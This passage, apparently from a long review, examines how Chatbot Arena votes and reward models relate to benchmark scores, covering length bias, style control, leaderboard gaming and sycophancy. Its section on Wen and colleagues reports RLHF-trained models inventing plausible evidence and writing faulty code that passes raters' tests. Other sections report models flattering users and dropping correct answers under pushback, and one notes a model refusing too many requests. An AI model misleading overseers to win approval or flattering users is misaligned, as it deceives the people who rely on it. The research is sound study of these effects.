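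The length bias came mainly from the reward models. Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in all three datasets, yet on the general questions the reward score's correlation with length was 0.72. The reward model had learned little about those answers except which was longer. When the researchers rebalanced the general-question dataset so that length no longer predicted the preferred answer, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

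### GPT-4o mini and style control

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a cheaper and presumably much smaller relative of GPT-4o. It tied with GPT-4o for first place on Arena, according to the electronics news site EEWorld, and many users found that hard to believe. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* points to two differences from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet: GPT-4o mini broke its answers into lists and short lines, and Claude refused too many requests. The second difference is substantive, because a refusal doesn't help someone with a reasonable request.

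The researchers who ran Arena responded in August 2024 with a correction called style control. They announced it in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which set out to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The correction adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and the z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study of reward models, give the calculation for each feature:

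z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

An answer of 600 tokens against one of 400 gives 0.2, which the method then rescales so that the features are comparable.

The scores and the β weights are estimated together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, β₁ becomes positive and accounts for those wins. A model that won mainly because its answers were long then gets a lower score, and a model that won with short answers gets a higher one. Length mattered more than formatting.

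EEWorld reported that the Claude models and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose in the ranking after style control. The large models' advantage was even clearer when only hard requests counted. So at least some of GPT-4o mini's success against larger models came from presentation.

Style control can also overcorrect. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, but style control attributes that win to style. It can miss other kinds of style, too. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to the number of emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that this analysis is observational, and that positive answers may also be better in ways the method doesn't measure.

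### What moved Arena's voters

Style control has no term for accuracy, so it can't measure how many votes a correct answer gains. Fradkin and colleagues included one in a statistical model fitted to 115,396 Arena votes from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. They kept another 12,921 votes to test it. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy alone.

They assume that a voter picks the answer with the higher utility, or rejects both if neither is good enough. In simplified form, the utility of an answer is

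U = b·x + c·m + δ − a·L(s) + ε

- x holds thirteen features of the answer, such as its length, tables, emoji and hedging, and b is the voter's taste for each.
- m holds three attributes of the model (its benchmark index, how much text it can take in, and whether it reasons before answering), and c is the voter's taste for them.
- δ is the model's remaining appeal to the average voter.
- L(s) is the loss from an accuracy score s below 10, and a is the weight the voter gives to accuracy.
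- ε is chance.

The table gives utility in logits, the unit of the Bradley-Terry scores. One logit equals about 174 Elo points. The values are for a voter with average tastes and an average request, comparing two answers that differ only in the way described.

| Difference between the answers | Logits | Elo points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 10 against 7 | 0.29 | 50 | 57% |
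| Accuracy score of 7 against 3 | 1.0 | 175 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 68 | 60% |
| Contains a table | 0.16 | 28 | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 0.10 | 17 | 52% |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | −17 | 48% |
| From a model ten benchmark points better | 0.12 | 21 | 53% |

Voters penalize serious errors much more than small ones. An answer with a score of 7 should beat a perfect answer about 52% of the time if it is one standard deviation longer. An answer with a score of 3 would have to be more than three standard deviations longer to win half the time.

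Fradkin and colleagues measure length on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's length by a fixed factor. A tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had 1,700 or more, which suggests a factor of roughly three. Voters may well prefer an answer three times as long for its content, so the 68 points are not purely a reward for style.

These figures also suggest that style decides more votes as models improve. The judge gave 40% of the answers a perfect 10. When both answers are accurate or nearly so, the difference in accuracy is worth few points, and a difference in length can easily outweigh it.

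Raters preferred neutral answers to assertive ones by 0.05 logits and to tentative ones by 0.10. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that assertive wording hides errors, probably because the two studies used different kinds of text. In the Arena data, 47% of answers were labelled "assertive", so the label must describe a much milder tone than the authoritative, persuasive one that Hosking and colleagues asked for.

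The last row of the table shows only a better model's advantage beyond accuracy and style. When the researchers left accuracy and style out of the calculation, ten benchmark points corresponded to 0.25 logits, or 43 Elo points. So roughly half of the better models' advantage seems to come from more accurate and better formatted answers.

When parameter count replaced the benchmark index in the same analysis, each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of size was associated with a gain of 0.08 logits in the odds of winning, again after controlling for accuracy and style. A model with ten times as many parameters would gain about 0.18 logits, or 32 Elo points, and beat the smaller model 55% of the time. This is an association across 105 models from different developers, and the sizes of the commercial ones must be estimates. Still, it implies that an ordinary difference in length or accuracy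 can cancel the advantage of a tenfold increase in size.

The accuracy scores are the weakest part of the study. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored both answers in about 1,400 contests. The two judges put 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high), but Claude agreed with fewer than half of the middle scores. Random errors like these usually make a factor look less important than it is, so voters may care more about accuracy than the table shows. The votes are also old for this field, and current models make fewer of the gross errors that voters penalized most.

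### How much voters differ

Most voters' tastes differ from the average. Adding a table wins an answer more votes on average, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users would prefer the same answer without one. They also estimate that 46% dislike emoji and only 9% prefer shorter answers. A developer who wants votes from everyone therefore risks less by making answers longer than by adding tables or emoji.

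Users also differ in how much accuracy affects their votes. In the main version of the statistical model, 16% of users give it no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average. A version that sorts users into three groups fits the votes better. Its largest group, 48% of users, gives accuracy roughly one-fifth of the average weight. Another 35% give it almost none, and the remaining 17% weigh it more than five times as heavily as the average user does. In this version, about a sixth of users account for nine-tenths of the total weight on accuracy.

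That doesn't mean a third of Arena's users are indifferent to the truth, because the researchers treated every vote as separate. A person who ignores accuracy when asking for a poem and insists on it when asking about medicine looks like two different users. Some voters may also want accuracy but be unable to judge it. The kind of request clearly matters, since errors count against an answer a little over half as much as average on requests where winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted.

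Since tastes differ, a model can gain a lot by adapting its style to one person. One study gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four plain instructions for each simulated user, such as to keep answers short or avoid emoji. The study predicts that the user would prefer the adapted answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 130 Elo points. A user with average tastes would prefer it only 49% of the time.

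Nearly all of this gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and little came from accuracy. Links made up 42% of it, and the calculation counts broken links the same as working ones. No one voted on these answers, so the 68% depends on the estimates of raters' tastes being right. If they are, a few lines of instructions can shift preferences by more than the estimated direct effect of a thousandfold increase in parameters.

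### When training for approval hides errors

RLHF trains a model on predicted approval, so it could teach the model to make errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

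For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from Arena votes and another with a reward model built for that kind of question. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged whether answers from before and after RLHF were correct.

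| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, raters judged correctness less accurately than random guessing would have. They put in at least as much effort as before, since the readers used all their time in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the code written after RLHF.

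RLHF changed the answers in ways that made errors harder to find. Beforehand, a model might start by defending one choice and end up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One rater cited made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. Faulty programs became harder to read, but they now passed the three to five tests that raters wrote for them. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training reinforced whatever earned the reward.

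Time limits probably made the effect larger. Raters had ten minutes for a program and three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Many Arena voters probably spend even less time. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their remaining errors fooled people far less often, so the problem was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

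### Which judgments improve with a larger reward model

A large enough reward model might catch errors that raters miss. Wang and colleagues, who work mainly on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, using user votes as preferences. They then tested the models on three kinds of judgment.

- **Spotting planted flaws:** Reward models of every size improved steadily with more training data. The flawed answers contained factual errors, or were well written but off the topic.
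- **Picking the correct answer in math, programming and science:** The largest model improved on every test. The 7-billion one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest made no progress on any.
- **Predicting people's or GPT-4's overall preferences:** More data brought no lasting improvement, and the 72-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one.

Style explains part of the third result. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy then rose when the shorter answer had won and held steady when the longer one had, so the model was gradually learning to rely less on length. Larger models depended on length less. Arena voters and GPT-4 still favored long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that stopped favoring them disagreed with those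 raters more often. After the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did predict Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Even after the researchers trained both models further on about 800,000 ordinary preference comparisons, the larger model was only slightly better at predicting Arena votes, at 68.9% against 66.8% for the smaller one. On questions from a harder version of MMLU, the larger model picked the correct answer out of two 79.3% of the time and the smaller one 70.3%. The tenfold increase in size therefore improved accuracy about four times as much on correctness as on votes.

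Votes may be hard to predict beyond this level. OpenAI's trained raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and Arena's voters have no common instructions. Stack Exchange may also be a poor guide to what Arena voters like, because its users tend to want short technical answers.

A developer who uses a larger reward model should get a chat model that is more accurate and less wordy, but shorter answers could lose it votes. When the two reward models each selected the best of 256 answers to the same request, the larger one selected shorter answers. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, the larger model's selections were clearly better than the smaller model's only after a correction for length.

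### Where flattery comes from

People may also reward a model for agreeing with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The usual explanation is that raters prefer flattering answers, so training on their preferences makes models flatter more. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on parts of this explanation.

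In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. On requests for personal advice, the average rate of flattery rose from 47% in the base models to 78% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 79% after preference training. Agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 72% to 85% and then to 89%. But the average rate at which models gave up a correct answer when the user objected fell from 68% to 55% and then to 52%.

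Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased flattery in four cases out of nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest late increase came during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rather than on raters' preferences, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points.

The researchers also looked for flattery in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanied agreement with the user, and measured how strongly samples of the training data produced it. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples produced it about equally on average. But training used 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly in each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

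Preference data may still contribute to the flattery pattern. In all three model families, the preferred answers produced it more strongly than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so an open model could pick up raters' tastes by imitating those models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The three models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model whose errors they could exploit.

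The second study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined the raters' choices themselves. The researchers used a language model to place answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. They also used it to assess whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim is not flattery.

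| Preference data | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena votes | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

*Gaps are in percentage points. In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed equally.*

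Overall, raters only mildly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and much of that preference appeared where the user was right. On Arena, however, when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the more agreeable answer won far more often than it lost. Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions, so they may be reluctant to vote for a model that tells them they behaved badly. Raters in the Community Alignment project, which set out to study people's differing values, slightly preferred answers that challenged such claims.

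A mild preference could still have a large effect. The datasets that Singhal and colleagues used favored long answers only slightly, but the reward models developed a strong bias toward them. The same could happen with agreement, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on these preferences. The evidence best fits the view that raters' choices add to flattery but are not its main source, at least in small open models. Large commercial models may be different, and outsiders cannot test them stage by stage because their developers don't publish the intermediate versions.

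Developers can also train flattery into a model without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a judge model to reward a 3-billion-parameter Llama for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose these qualities because judges tended to confuse them with agreement. For each of the 20 qualities, the model rewarded for it endorsed unjustified claims more often than the model rewarded for its opposite, though the average difference was only 3 percentage points.

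Adding a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised the rate of unjustified agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

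## How closely do human ratings follow benchmark scores?

Human ratings follow benchmark scores quite closely when the models differ widely in ability. Among models of similar ability, the two often give different rankings, and a developer can raise one without raising the other.

### Four sizes of Llama 2

The best evidence that human ratings agree with benchmark scores comes from Meta's Llama 2. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. All four had the same amount of base training and the same kinds of tuning.

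Raters saw an answer from one of the Llama models beside an answer from GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. They judged 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair, and 2,104 people took part in all.

The researchers sorted the ratings into 55 categories and subcategories, such as factual questions, writing and code. They compared the ratings in each one with each of 160 benchmark scores, counting the subjects within MMLU separately. Each of the 8,800 resulting correlations measures how closely the four models' average ratings in a category follow their scores on a benchmark.

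Most correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings were strongly positive. Some of the highest were for HellaSwag, TriviaQA and several MMLU subjects, including nutrition and sociology. The second-highest was for a less familiar test of whether a model will follow an instruction that goes against its usual behavior. People would understandably value this in an assistant.

The exceptions fell into two groups. Ratings for safety, and for requests designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into such answers, or that the safety tests may not be very good. Ratings for language assistance (making a sentence friendlier, for example) and for open questions had no correlation with most benchmarks. The result for open questions surprised the researchers because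 some of the benchmarks consist of such questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from the benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three models' scores and ratings, used it to predict the fourth model's ratings, and repeated this for each model in turn. The predictions were generally close, but the researchers warn against reading too much into a result from so few models.

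### What four models can show

With 2,104 raters, each model's average rating should be fairly precise. But each correlation is based on only four models, which differ mainly in size, so any two quantities that rise with size will be correlated across them. For example, a model's file size would also correlate with its ratings, even though it isn't a useful measure of an assistant's quality.

The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its abstract suggests. Within one family, a larger model usually gets better benchmark scores and better ratings, much as in Anthropic's experiments. This doesn't mean people will prefer a model whose developer raised its benchmark scores another way, such as by changing the training data.

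Chance is also a bigger problem than it looks. If two normally distributed measures have no real relationship, the probability density of the correlation r between them, in a sample of n models, is

f(r) ∝ (1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2)

With n = 4 and no true correlation, every value of r between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction would arise by chance 20% of the time, and only one of at least 0.95 would pass the usual 5% test. If the observed correlation is 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.45 to nearly 1.

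Comparing ranks instead of scores doesn't help much. There are 24 ways to order four models, so two unrelated measures would produce the same order about 4% of the time.

Most of the 8,800 correlations were positive, whereas about half would be negative if they were independent and only chance were at work. But they are far from independent, so their number doesn't make up for having so few models. A model that does well on MMLU's nutrition questions probably does well on its sociology questions too, and people who like its recipes probably like its travel advice. If nearly all the benchmarks share one pattern across the four models, and nearly all the ratings share another, then the thousands of correlations amount to little more than one comparison between two patterns.

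The researchers also used singular value decomposition to break the table of correlations into its underlying patterns. They found only three patterns with any weight, which they interpret as three underlying dimensions of performance, but the number three follows from having four models. Calculating a correlation starts with subtracting each measure's average over the models. The four numbers that remain add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. A table built from them therefore can't contain more than three patterns, and random numbers would also have produced three.

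The weight of each pattern could still be informative. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the largest pattern as a factor for general ability, but in this family it could equally be a factor for model size.

The predictions have a similar weakness. With around 150 benchmark scores and only three models to fit, countless formulas match the data perfectly. When the held-out model has 13 or 34 billion parameters, its size is between those of the others, so almost any formula that tracks size will predict its ratings roughly correctly. A harder test would use models from many developers and check whether benchmark scores predict ratings better than parameter count does.

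### Why the range of models matters

The same relationship between benchmarks and ratings can look strong or weak depending on which models are in the sample. Suppose one part of a model's rating follows its benchmark scores, and another part comes from things the benchmarks miss, such as style. If the two parts are independent, the correlation between benchmark scores and ratings is

r = s_b / √(s_b² + s_e²)

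where s_b is the standard deviation of the first part across the models and s_e is the standard deviation of the second.

In this illustration, s_e is 20 Elo points throughout. For a group that ranges from old, weak models to the newest ones, s_b might be 100 points, which gives a correlation of 0.98. Among the leading models, s_b might be only 10 points, and the correlation drops to 0.45 even though the raters and benchmarks are the same. A benchmark can therefore rank all models well and still be a poor guide to which of the top ten models people will like best.

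The Llama 2 models are an example of agreement within a family. On Arena's text board of 22 November 2026, which ranks 427 models, the chat versions with 70, 13 and 7 billion parameters were 378th, 394th and 411th. They ranked in order of size, but models from other families ranked between and above them. Llama 3 8B Instruct, from Meta's next generation, was 347th, and Falcon 180B Chat was 390th.

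### Microsoft's phi models

Microsoft's phi models score high on benchmarks but get weak human ratings. They are small and trained largely on synthetic data (text written by other models), much of it in the style of textbooks and exercises. In 2024, Microsoft reported that Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 69% on MMLU and rivaled GPT-3.5. On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, the three listed versions of Phi-3 Mini ranked between 392nd and 401st, while two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked 346th and 356th.

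Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, is a clearer example of human ratings differing from benchmark scores. Microsoft reported an MMLU score of 84.8% for Phi-4 and 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But in Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes, GPT-4o mini was 277th and Phi-4 was 331st. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model less than a third of Phi-4's size, ranked 36 places above Phi-4.

The gap between Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 almost closes on technical requests. When Arena counts only votes on software and IT, Gemma 3 4B drops to 315th and Phi-4 rises to 321st, while GPT-4o mini stays ahead of both at 288th. Part of Phi-4's low rank therefore seems to come from the kinds of requests people make, since it does better on subjects closer to the ones benchmarks mostly test.

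Most likely, textbook-style data prepares a model better for exams than for conversation, as the FLAN v2 data did in the QLoRA experiments. Some test questions, or close copies of them, may also have been in the training data, or voters may have disliked the way the models wrote. Ranks alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. They are also a crude measure, because many models in the lower half of the table have similar scores, so a gap of 36 places could be a small difference in points.

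### Training on Arena's own requests

A developer can also raise a model's ratings without a matching rise in its benchmark scores, by training it on the kind of requests its raters will make. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this. Most of its researchers worked at Cohere, which has submitted several models to Arena, so they had inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters on about 166,000 examples each. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, using GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

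| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% with the change in fine-tuning data is equivalent to about 200 Elo points, which would be a very large gain on a preference leaderboard. MMLU scores fell only slightly overall, though the middle mixture scored lowest.

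No people voted in this experiment, so the real effect on Arena could be smaller. The researchers justify using ArenaHard by citing the 98.6% correlation between its model rankings and Arena's. But a test that correctly ranks models of very different abilities can still be a poor measure of how much people would notice a change in one model's training. GPT-4o may also have favored a style that the model learned from the Arena data. The two sources of data probably differed in other ways too, such as the quality of the answers.

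The researchers call the result a sign of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. The result can also be read more favorably. OpenAI improved InstructGPT by training it on requests like those of its customers, and few people would call that overfitting. There was also little reason to expect training on Arena conversations to raise scores on a multiple-choice exam. Whether the 200 points represent a better assistant depends on how closely Arena's requests resemble those of other users.

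Some evidence suggests that Arena's requests are unusual. At the time of the study, the site limited each request to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. In a public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Many requests also recur. Of the requests Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's data has therefore already seen part of the next month's test, although Arena's filter for identical requests reduces this advantage.

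Access to this data was very uneven. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. Developers that run their own models for Arena see every request those models get. The study shows how much a company could gain by training on these requests, but not that any company did so.

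### Choosing among private variants

Developers can also raise their scores by testing models privately on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March.

To see how much luck can add, suppose a developer submits N variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error with standard error σ, and the developer keeps the highest. On average,

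best measured score = true score + m(N) × σ

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. After 1,000 decisive votes σ is about 11 points, so the best of ten identical variants would seem about 17 points better than it really is. That is half the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026. With four times as many votes per variant, the gain would halve.

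The researchers checked this on the real site by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a margin of error of around 20 points.

They then submitted two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

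A simulation also produced large gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated variants differed in true quality, so both figures combine luck with real improvement and don't measure the size of the error.

Arena disputed the study, saying that it invited every developer to submit models for testing and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. Its label for preliminary scores addresses luck more directly, because votes cast after release are not subject to the same selection. If the winning variant had 1,000 votes before release and got 4,000 afterwards, only about a fifth of the lucky gain would remain even if Arena counted them all, or around 3 points in the example above.

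New votes can't remove the other part of the gain. If voters really do prefer one of ten variants, it will keep its lead, as it should on a site that measures preferences. But the developer has then selected a model for its ratings, and if the variants would have ranked differently on benchmarks, that choice widens the gap between ratings and benchmark scores. The researchers had this problem with their own model, since each of its two versions did slightly better on different benchmarks.

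### Models that no longer receive votes

Arena also stops showing most models after a while to make room for others, which weakens its comparisons between old and new models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than commercial ones.

The Bradley-Terry formula can handle missing matches as long as the models' relative strengths stay the same, but those strengths may change if the requests change. The researchers simulated four models and two types of task, and gradually moved from the first type to the second. One model, B, beat another, D, 90% of the time on the first type of task but only 20% on the second. When D stayed in the competition throughout, the final ranking reflected both types. When D dropped out halfway, B's early wins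 still counted, but B never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. The final order of the four models changed completely.

The win rates in this simulation were extreme, so we can't use it to estimate how large the distortion is on Arena. But the mix of requests on Arena has changed. The share in languages other than English, for example, grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. The phi and Llama 2 models' ranks depend on votes on an earlier mix of requests, which is another reason not to make too much of a difference of a few places.

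### Benchmark leaders and Arena leaders in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, leads two broad collections of benchmarks. It scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and ranked first in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. But Arena's voters saw it as one of several good models for ordinary conversation.

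The table uses the latest Arena scores, for the week of 23 to 29 November, as published by IT之家. Scores from the two boards are not comparable.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Arena, text | Arena, web development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | highest | 1,502 ± 8 (8th) | 1,822 ± 15 (1st) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | not in the top 10 | 1,761 ± 14 (7th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1,527 ± 10 (1st) | 1,769 ± 15 (4th) |
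| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 1,507 ± 6 (5th) | 1,820 ± 11 (2nd) |

Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 on the text board is about twice the margin of error on the difference, so it is probably real. It is also small, since voters would choose Carbon's answer in about 54% of decisive comparisons.

Fable 5.2's position among Anthropic's models is more striking. The week before, IT之家 listed it seventh with 1,503 points, the same score as the older Claude Opus 4.6. A week later the two had swapped places, one point apart, and Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.7 were all within two points of Fable 5.2. Anthropic had made clear progress on benchmarks in the meantime. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's index of 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch later put at 169. The ten-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable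 5.2 is only approximate, because Epoch's scores can shift as results come in.

Opus 4.6's vote total did not grow between the two weeks, so its score depends on older votes than Fable 5.2's does. A change in the requests could explain part of the apparent tie, but it would be quite a coincidence for such changes to cancel out Anthropic's progress for four models.

A more likely reason is that Opus 4.6 already answers most everyday requests well, so people vote on style. Fradkin and colleagues' finding that ten more benchmark points go with only 43 more Elo points fits this explanation. The extra capability is also expensive. Arena puts the median cost of a task at $0.24 for Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting and $0.07 for Opus 4.6 at "High".

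OpenAI's models show a similar gap. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, but it was not among the 15 models that Arena displayed with scores on 22 November. Either it had too few votes to be listed, or it scored no higher than the fifteenth-place model's 1,493 points. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had been on the text board since September and was also outside the top 15, although it led Epoch's index when Lee wrote.

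The results are different when people ask for a working website. On Arena's web development board, Fable 5.2 is tied for first with Opus 5.5, and its 61-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra corresponds to an expected win rate of 59%. Voters can try out what each model built, so they are less likely to miss a failure than a wrong fact in a paragraph.

Technical subject matter alone doesn't explain the change. When Arena counts only text votes on software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon is still first, and Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are in the top seven. GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol are also in the top 15, but Fable 5.2 is not. So Fable 5.2's advantage is much smaller when it only has to discuss programming than when it has to build something.

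Fable 5.2 has its largest lead on Arena's agent board, which ranks models on longer tasks done with tools. It scores 27.4% (±3 points), against 19.1% (±2 points) for Opus 5.5 in second place. GPT-6.2 Astra is seventh. This board is only partly a preference rating. According to Arena's changelog, the board also uses signs of success or failure in people's behavior, such as whether they download the files a model made or have to ask again.

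Even on web development, the votes don't simply follow the general index. Opus 5.5 is below both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on the index but more than 50 points above them on the web development board. A narrower benchmark might predict such votes better. When Lee split Epoch's index by subject, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

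Human ratings also depend on what the models are asked to build. Artificial Analysis runs a test in which human graders compare interactive 3D scenes built by different models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads that test with 1,318 points and Fable 5.2 has 1,271, but Fable 5.2 ranks higher on Arena's web development board.

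## Do the findings hold for assistants in everyday use?

Most of the ratings discussed so far came from people judging one answer or a short conversation. Evidence from everyday use is mixed. A blend of small models kept an entertainment app's users more engaged than a much larger model did, and programmers choosing between suggestions in their editor barely favored large models over small ones. On longer tasks that involve tools, though, an AI developer's cheaper models usually do worse than its expensive ones. Two cases from April 2025 show that a model can earn good ratings before release and disappoint people afterwards.

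### InstructGPT becomes the default

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Customers had been trying InstructGPT for more than a year, and about half of the API's traffic went through it before the switch. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, said that those with access already preferred it to GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*.

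These customers were running their own products on the models, so their choices are better evidence of usefulness than a paid rater's. But a company whose software already worked with GPT-3 had little reason to rewrite its prompts, so the traffic figure may understate how many would have chosen InstructGPT if they were starting from scratch. Traffic also gives a few heavy users more weight than many light ones.

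The switch is weaker evidence about model size. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), repeated that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to GPT-3, but did not give the sizes of the models that customers were getting. According to a footnote, these were updated versions that OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method. A customer who moved from the largest GPT-3 to an equally large InstructGPT would count as preferring InstructGPT. The traffic therefore shows that customers wanted tuned models, but it doesn't show that they would accept small ones.

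### A blend of small models on a companion app

Chai is an app on which people chat with AI companions for entertainment. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether several small models could together hold people's interest as well as one large model. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app.

Their "blend" combined two models of 6 billion parameters and one of 13 billion. For each reply, the software picked one of the three at random. The chosen model was given the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so it could take on some of their style. The large model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers describe as having 175 billion parameters.

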